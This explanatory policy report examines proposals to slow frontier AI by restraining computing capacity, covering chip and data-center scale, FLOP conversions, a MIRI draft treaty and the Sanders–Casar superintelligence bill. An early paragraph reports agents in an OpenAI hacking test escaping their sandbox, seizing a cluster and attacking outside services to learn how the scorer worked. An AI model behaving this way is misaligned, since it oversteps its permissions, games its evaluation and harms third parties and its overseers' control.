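# Slowing Frontier AI by Restraining Computing Capacity

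## Computing capacity and the points where it can be restrained

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, require very large numbers of specialized chips, both to create them and to run them for customers. This computing capacity is usually called compute. Methods spread through papers and rumor, and anyone can copy data, but someone has to manufacture, buy, house and power each chip. That makes compute an obvious place to try to slow AI development, and the proposals include treaties, licenses, taxes, construction bans and pledges among companies.

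### Why some people want a brake and others don't

Much of the current worry is that AI companies will soon hand AI research over to AI systems, and that models will then improve faster than anyone can test or contain them. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing the frontier without stopping it. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's reasoning and found the evidence uneven. AI systems are getting better at software engineering very quickly, which supports the claim that automated research is close. Whether automation speeds up AI progress as a whole is less clear. Anthropic's own measurements show a steeper trend with its recent Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its benchmarks as of August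 2026.

In the same month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own through software. According to IFP, the agents broke out of their sealed test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The incident is good evidence that developers sometimes fail to control their own models, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. Fewer chips would not have fixed the test environment, though a slower schedule might have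 left more time to check it.

Opponents argue that a delay would hold back economic growth and new technologies such as cures for diseases. The US administration firmly opposes a delay. President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have voiced support for some managed pace. IFP takes a middle position. It wants the government to prepare for pacing, but it also wants more American data centers and tighter controls on chip exports, so that the US has a longer lead and more time to deal with the risks.

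### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One such calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation used by a finished job is measured in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. Computing capacity varies a lot between chip makers and generations, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

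Training a large model takes far more chips than fit in one machine, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts. Fans can't remove all the heat from the Nvidia rack, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and big chillers outside the building expel the heat. The chillers are visible in satellite images, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks the popular comparison with the secret Manhattan Project is poor.

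A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. A data center is the place that houses chips, and it doesn't always contain exactly one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also lists a study of a single training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Developers have had little reason to spread out training runs while single sites keep growing so fast, but a rule on building size might give them one.

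### Training, inference and research

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. A model consists of a vast set of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training on a large and varied body of data, followed by smaller rounds of fine-tuning. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, such as when it answers a user's question. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but with hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that it can do so by several orders of magnitude.

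Research compute is used for all of development, including experiments, data generation and training, and not just for one giant training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research compute budgets that went to the final runs behind released models. The share was about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 ($500 million out of $5 billion), 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed the spending. The sample is small, and these are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because other research jobs leave chips idle more often.

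Most estimates of a model's "training compute" count only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A limit based on the narrower definition would not restrict the experiments developers run to find out what works.

A company's chip count does not show how much of its compute goes to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages all of this compute as one shared pool.

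The categories also overlap. When a company's researchers use an AI agent to work on experiments, the chips are technically doing inference, but the purpose is research. As AI systems do more AI research, the distinction between "training" and "inference" will become less useful for separating AI development from other uses of computing.

### From megawatts to operations

An inspector can find out how much electricity a site draws far more easily than how many FLOP it performs, so it helps to be able to convert power into computation. A 100-megawatt site full of H100s serves as an example.

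Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server equipment, and again by 1.14 for cooling and other building overhead, the average for specialized AI facilities in 2023. That comes to 1.45 kilowatts per chip, close to the round figure of 1.4, and the site holds about 70,000 chips. Assume that each one performs 5×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and that they all run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

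70,000 × 5×10¹⁴ × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), took around 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The site would need five to six months to do that much computation.

The assumed speed is the least certain input. Denain and Wu give a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit calculations on the H800, a close relative of the H100 with the same peak. They assume that developers get only 15–35% of the peak in pre-training, partly because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100. They assume even less in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. But some developers now train with coarser 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.5×10¹⁵. A third of that is 5×10¹⁴, so the assumed speed suits an efficient 8-bit run and is too high for most others.

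The power figure may also be a bit low. A second Epoch AI estimate, based on newer Nvidia systems at peak operation, has a total multiplier of 2.44, which would mean 1.7 kilowatts per H100.

| Assumption | Chips in 100 MW | Useful FLOP per second, per chip | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working figure | 70,000 | 5×10¹⁴ | 2.7×10²⁶ |
| More power per chip (1.7 kW) | 59,000 | 5×10¹⁴ | 2.3×10²⁶ |
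| 16-bit numbers, 35% of peak | 70,000 | 3.5×10¹⁴ | 1.9×10²⁶ |
| 16-bit numbers, 15% of peak | 70,000 | 1.5×10¹⁴ | 0.8×10²⁶ |

Assuming ninety days without a pause is also generous. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance keep the average power draw of large AI sites at 60–80% of capacity. For H100s, 2.7×10²⁶ is therefore near the top of the plausible range, and the true figure could be a third of that.

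Newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with 1.27 for an actual H100, so each megawatt there supports about 50% more compute. A fixed legal limit in megawatts would therefore allow more compute every year.

### The scale of the buildout

A 100-megawatt site is no longer large. In Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, the largest site by power is Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 is the largest by compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million. Two Chinese sites with recent estimates are far smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's data,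 Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or about 12% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The record for computing capacity was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since then, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so compute per watt has risen by about 40% a year. This matches the gain in AI hardware efficiency that Epoch AI reports.

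Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The top of that range is slightly lower than it was in July because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. In the US, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

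### From money to use

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI notes that they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so financing, the first link in the chain, falls largely to these cloud companies. The cloud companies now borrow heavily, and five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Taxes on computing capacity and limits on data center credit act at this stage by making expansion more expensive.

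Companies that have the money then need land and electricity. The Abilene site needs about $32 billion and two years or so of construction, though xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus in 122 days. Moratoriums, which are temporary legal stops on building or connecting data centers, apply at this stage, as do licenses for large sites. The authority that issues the permit can enforce them fairly easily, but it can't stop a company from building in the next state, or in Malaysia, where Epoch AI already counts one of the five largest sites by power.

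Chips are the next link. Licenses apply to the chips themselves, and a treaty cap on cluster size would apply once they are installed. American export rules already forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies can still use such chips remotely in someone else's data center, a loophole to expect in other chip controls.

The last link is use. Measures that restrain it include a treaty cap on training runs, a national pause on runs above a training threshold, quotas that reserve part of a company's chips for existing models, and agreements among companies to slow down. A training threshold is the total FLOP above which the law requires developers to report a run, or restricts or bans it. Use is also the hardest link to observe. Epoch AI acknowledges that once a data center is standing, outsiders often don't know for sure who is computing inside it, let alone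 what they are computing.

### Stock, growth and use

Proposals that act on the same chips can do very different things. One may limit how much computing capacity exists, another how fast it grows, and a third what people may do with it.

If the US stopped all construction tomorrow, that would limit growth, but existing capacity would remain. Colossus 2 would still have its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which by the conversion above could perform about 4.3×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than eight times the Grok 4 training run. A ban on new orders would also be slow to take effect, since Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

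A limit on the stock, such as a ceiling on total chips, would be more restrictive and would affect more people outside frontier AI. The world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025. Most of the people a general ceiling would affect are not training frontier models.

Limits on use avoid that. IFP's version of pacing would keep every chip running but move compute away from the riskiest automated research and toward serving customers or making models safer. Customers would lose little and might gain. But a company that changes its mind or cheats can quickly switch the chips back to research, whereas building a new data center usually takes a year or two.

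## A treaty cap on training runs and chip clusters

One of the strictest proposals for restraining compute is a draft treaty that would freeze frontier AI worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a catastrophe if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think researchers are nowhere near knowing how to make such a system safe, so they want governments to block its development until that changes, possibly for decades.

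The draft caps the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. It also bans some research, because a better method can reach the same capability with less compute and so get around both caps.

### What the treaty would forbid

Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and the data in advance, estimate the total FLOP and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run could start. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

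The ban would cover models that are already old. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August, at about 5×10²⁴, five times the limit. Grok 4, at around 5×10²⁶, is at 500 times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4, so no company could legally repeat even GPT-4's training.

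People could keep using existing models, including ChatGPT, but much better successors would stop arriving. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download, so nobody could recall them. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body, which would track chips, organize inspections and update the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

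Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It's hard to see who would make the United States or China obey that rule. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests, as one option, that the two countries install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

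### Why sixteen chips

The draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An unmonitored building could hold two standard eight-chip servers but not three. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The conversion from megawatts to FLOP assumed that one H100 performs 5×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Sixteen of them perform 8×10¹⁵, and dividing a run's total FLOP by that speed gives its length:

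10²² FLOP: 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

10²⁴ FLOP: 125 million seconds, or about 4 years

5×10²⁶ FLOP: 62.5 billion seconds, or about 2,000 years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and 2 years, half the first two times, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of the chip's peak speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. Under either estimate, someone with legal hardware could cross the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level.

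The lower limit on further training is harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two legal servers, reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 145 days, or 73 days at the speed assumed in the paper. Someone with those servers could retrain a downloaded model past the limit in less than half a year, and inspectors would have no particular reason to visit. The treaty would make this illegal, but the cluster cap wouldn't prevent it.

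One online critic of the draft called its cap of 16 H100s too low. The largest training runs so far, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, haven't caused a catastrophe, so the critic thought the treaty should allow anything clearly weaker. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years for a run of that size, far longer than any ban would last. By the critic's calculation, the cap could be about 64 H100s if private clusters had to stay 50 years from matching today's largest runs and methods improved tenfold in the meantime.

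The authors replied that the gap between 10²⁴ and 5×10²⁶ FLOP explains most of the disagreement. They want to keep private clusters from reaching the lower figure, which 64 H100s would reach in one year. They also thought the critic should assume 8-bit training, which is faster. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that their limit is so far below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, methods will improve before any treaty takes effect, and current models are already very capable.

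The tenfold allowance is the weakest part of the critic's argument. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and at that rate methods improve tenfold in about two years. But the same rate also weakens the case for a cap of 16 chips rather than 64. The lower cap makes a run take four times as long, which about 15 months of such progress would cancel out. Whether the research ban works therefore matters much more than the choice between 16 and 64.

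### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors would start with the largest sites, which could break the ban fastest and are the easiest to find. The table shows the draft's schedule next to the time each cluster would need to break the ban, assuming the same chip speed as above.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Draft's target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
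| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 8 months | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

The draft is inconsistent about the last row. Its treaty text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the cap and move it into a monitored site, but the estimate in its appendix for finding the smallest of these clusters is two years.

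The search begins with a legal requirement that anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents report them. The owners of big, well-known data centers can hardly avoid reporting, but someone who wants to cheat will not report.

Officials then compare the declarations with the sales records of chip makers and server builders. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how many chips can be traced using public information. Epoch AI's data traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of these. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace, and Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Inspectors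 who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its rows of cooling towers or big chillers look out of place next to a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, but the result makes physical sense because smaller sites can use common cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioners.

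Electricity records are another clue, because data centers draw steady power day and night and most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all the aluminum smelters, which is feasible because there aren't many. Inspections wouldn't work for finding a 100-kilowatt site, because its electricity use looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

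Investigators can also interview the technicians, suppliers and cooling engineers needed to build a data center for leads. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Secret state projects are vulnerable to exposure in these ways because they need a lot of staff, whereas a small site might have only a few trusted employees.

Checking compliance eventually requires visiting suspected sites. The draft treaty provides for such visits at short notice, called challenge inspections. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the council, so the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion, and each side's intelligence agencies would keep watching, but neither is as good as inspecting the site.

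### Tracking new chips

Tracking new chips is easier because so few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

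Under the draft, inspectors would register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and sale, and confirm its installation at a monitored site. To move chips later, an owner would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write them off and secretly repair them. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

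Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would work today because nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and a small theft matters more if a dangerous training run needs fewer chips. China is developing its own chip industry, which it would have to open to inspectors. Taiwan's diplomatic status is awkward, but it already admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the nuclear treaty, and the draft proposes a similar arrangement.

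Chips might one day report their location by responding to signals from servers in known places. The delay in each response would show how far from the server the chip could be. This depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect good versions of such on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cameras and regular visits, and would also need a way to tell training from inference at the sites they monitor.

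### Hidden sites and scattered clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they can't rule out a secret government site of 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 10,000 could break the 10²⁴ ban in less than three days and match Grok 4's training run in about three years. A site with 100,000 could match Grok 4 in four months. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but on this evidence the treaty would restrain companies much more reliably than determined governments.

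A cheater could also spread chips over many small sites. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links between their servers or work together on a job. A joint training run on 16 H100s in each of 100 apartments would therefore still be illegal, but it might be very hard to notice. Those 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if the distance between them didn't slow them down, or in about five months if it cut their speed by 90%.

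The size of that loss is the main unknown. The chips would have to exchange their results over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the cables in a data center. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that distributed training could let groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. Their forecast concerned much bigger groups than 16 chips, and the study that Epoch AI lists covers one run spread over a dozen distant sites, far fewer than a hundred apartments. The apartment scheme is therefore a plausible loophole, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would work well.

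The draft's main answer to distributed training is to ban research on it. This might keep the methods from improving, but developers would still know the existing ones. Inspectors could also restrict monitored sites' network connections so that their chips could serve users but couldn't easily join a training run elsewhere.

### The 2023 draft

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a short treaty with the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to follow safety rules above a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. The biggest difference from the MIRI draft is that their treaty bans possessing and using AI systems above the upper limit, as well as developing them. Read literally, it would now outlaw GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which the MIRI draft lets people keep.

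The 2023 text is also much vaguer about enforcement. It requires countries to declare "large concentrations" of hardware but, as one reader pointed out, does not define "large". Members would negotiate an inspection agency later. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force, even if neither was the United States or China. Instead of banning research, the treaty would have members meet every year in Geneva to adjust the limit as methods improved.

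The policy paper behind the treaty suggested creating a multinational consortium exempt from the cap. The same reader objected that a run too dangerous for a company doesn't become safe because an international body does it. The objection has merit if the danger is that nobody can control the resulting system, but a consortium could help if the danger is careless companies racing each other. The MIRI draft is mostly in line with the objection, although it mentions a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

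Miotti's position has since become more permissive. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, his 2025 plan with other colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, bans only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires licenses from 10²⁵. A company could still train a model like Grok 4 under that plan with a license. Supporters of a cap can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 on where to set it.

### Lost benefits, inspections and the research ban

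Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that specialized research in areas such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery could continue. That's a decent answer for today's users, but it doesn't help a patient whose cure depends on a much better general model.

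Much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. The authors consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and few people would disagree if they accepted the number. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or who expects AI to prevent other disasters, could reasonably reject the treaty. People also disagree about how long a halt should last. The authors say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but aren't confident it would be enough. Some AI companies hope to speed up safety research by having AI systems do it. The authors answer that early systems may not be capable enough, and that those that are capable enough may already be dangerous.

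Chinese officials would inspect American data centers, and American officials would inspect Chinese ones. Because secrets could leak, the draft forbids inspectors to carry away data or storage devices, and it allows fewer foreign visits and more automated monitoring at sensitive military sites. But a government would be most likely to cheat at those sites.

Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The authors reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivaled power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it's decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

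The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary in this case. The draft treaty restricts research on methods that would greatly increase general capability or reduce the compute it needs, as well as on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The treaty body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Without such a ban, the authors argue, the cluster cap would have to shrink by a factor of three each year, falling from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers.

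A research ban would be easiest to enforce at the top companies, which employ roughly 5,000 researchers by the authors' estimate. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The authors admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment of its creation, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. A research ban would probably slow progress a lot by taking away money, jobs and publications, but it wouldn't stop it completely, so the caps would still have to tighten over time.

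An important assumption in the draft has also become outdated. The draft leaves inference mostly unrestricted because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. Companies now use much stronger models for AI research. If a model can do that research, a ban on large training runs won't stop it. Scher and colleagues say that a treaty would then have to control inference too, with more invasive inspections.

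### Where the United States and China stand

The authors don't expect anyone to sign the full treaty soon, and they sketch a gradual path toward it. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids, and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

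The United States and China have taken only a few early steps. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, which limits one use of AI but not its development. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The channel and the dialogue provide for communication but do not cap training runs or chips. Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, so he is unlikely to propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

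## A national pause above a training threshold

The United States could also pause frontier AI on its own, without an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed this in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and stop work on every AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department has safety rules in place. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In March, he had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt data center construction.

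The limit of 10²⁵ is ten times the one in the MIRI treaty, and it would bind only one country. But that country's government could enforce it with prosecutors, courts and the power to demand company records, and a developer couldn't escape a federal law by moving to another state.

### What the bill would forbid

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that under the House bill an AI system generally counts as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, keeps a developer from escaping the limit by switching number formats. The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

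During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, and companies couldn't deploy one they hadn't already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains.

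Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorization and forfeit assets. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

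A separate ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", however much computation was used to train them. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, adds the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Today's chatbots can write convincing lies, and AI companies already use their models for research. A strict regulator could therefore use this ban against products now on the market, so it may matter more than the training threshold.

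### How low the line is

On the earlier assumptions, a 100-megawatt site holds 70,000 H100s, which together perform 3.5×10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second. The time it needs to reach the threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ 3.5×10¹⁹ ≈ 286,000 seconds, or about 3.3 days

With the slowest chip speed considered earlier, it would take 11 days. Colossus 2 would need about five hours. A developer without a data center could do it by renting 1,000 H100s for less than eight months. That is about 5.6 million chip-hours, or roughly $11 million at $2 each.

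About 30 models had crossed the threshold by 2025. Meta reports using 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download. Training Grok 4 took 50 times the threshold. Developers rarely publish training totals for newer models, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.6 are almost certainly above the threshold too. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below it.

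The pause would therefore stop the next generation of models at every leading American company, but it would allow fairly capable smaller ones. These would also get better. The sponsors' summaries don't mention a ban on research into more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a legal training run could match Grok 4 by around early 2029, about three and a half years after Grok 4's release.

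The secretary could use the yearly adjustment to keep up with better methods, as LawAI, a legal research group, recommends for compute thresholds in general. But companies would press the secretary for a higher threshold so that ordinary products escape regulation, and people worried about superintelligence would press for a lower one.

### Earlier thresholds

Governments have used similar numbers before, mainly to decide which developers must report to them or take precautions.

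| Rule | Threshold | Time at a 100 MW site | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | 33 days | Developers report training plans and safety tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | Developers notify regulators, test the model and reduce its risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | 33 days | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents |
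| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | Nobody may train, modify or fine-tune the system during the pause |

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EU rule is still in force. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't.

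A stricter American bill from 2025, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to disclose information about an advanced system before deploying it, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The copy of the bill on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, but the bill doesn't pause training.

A reporting threshold that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, but a ban with too low a threshold stops harmless work and may send someone to prison. The Sanders bill uses the EU's number for a much harsher purpose, so it needs a more careful definition of what counts.

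### Counting operations

A model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. Its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Total training compute is therefore roughly six times the parameters times the tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

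6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ operations

An inspector could instead count the operations the chips actually performed. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. A run that is legal under the bill at 8×10²⁴ operations by the formula would then be illegal at 1.07×10²⁵ by the hardware count.

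Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model first generates many attempts at a problem, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them, which takes about six. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one. Generation then uses 20 operations for every six used for learning, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss 77% of the compute.

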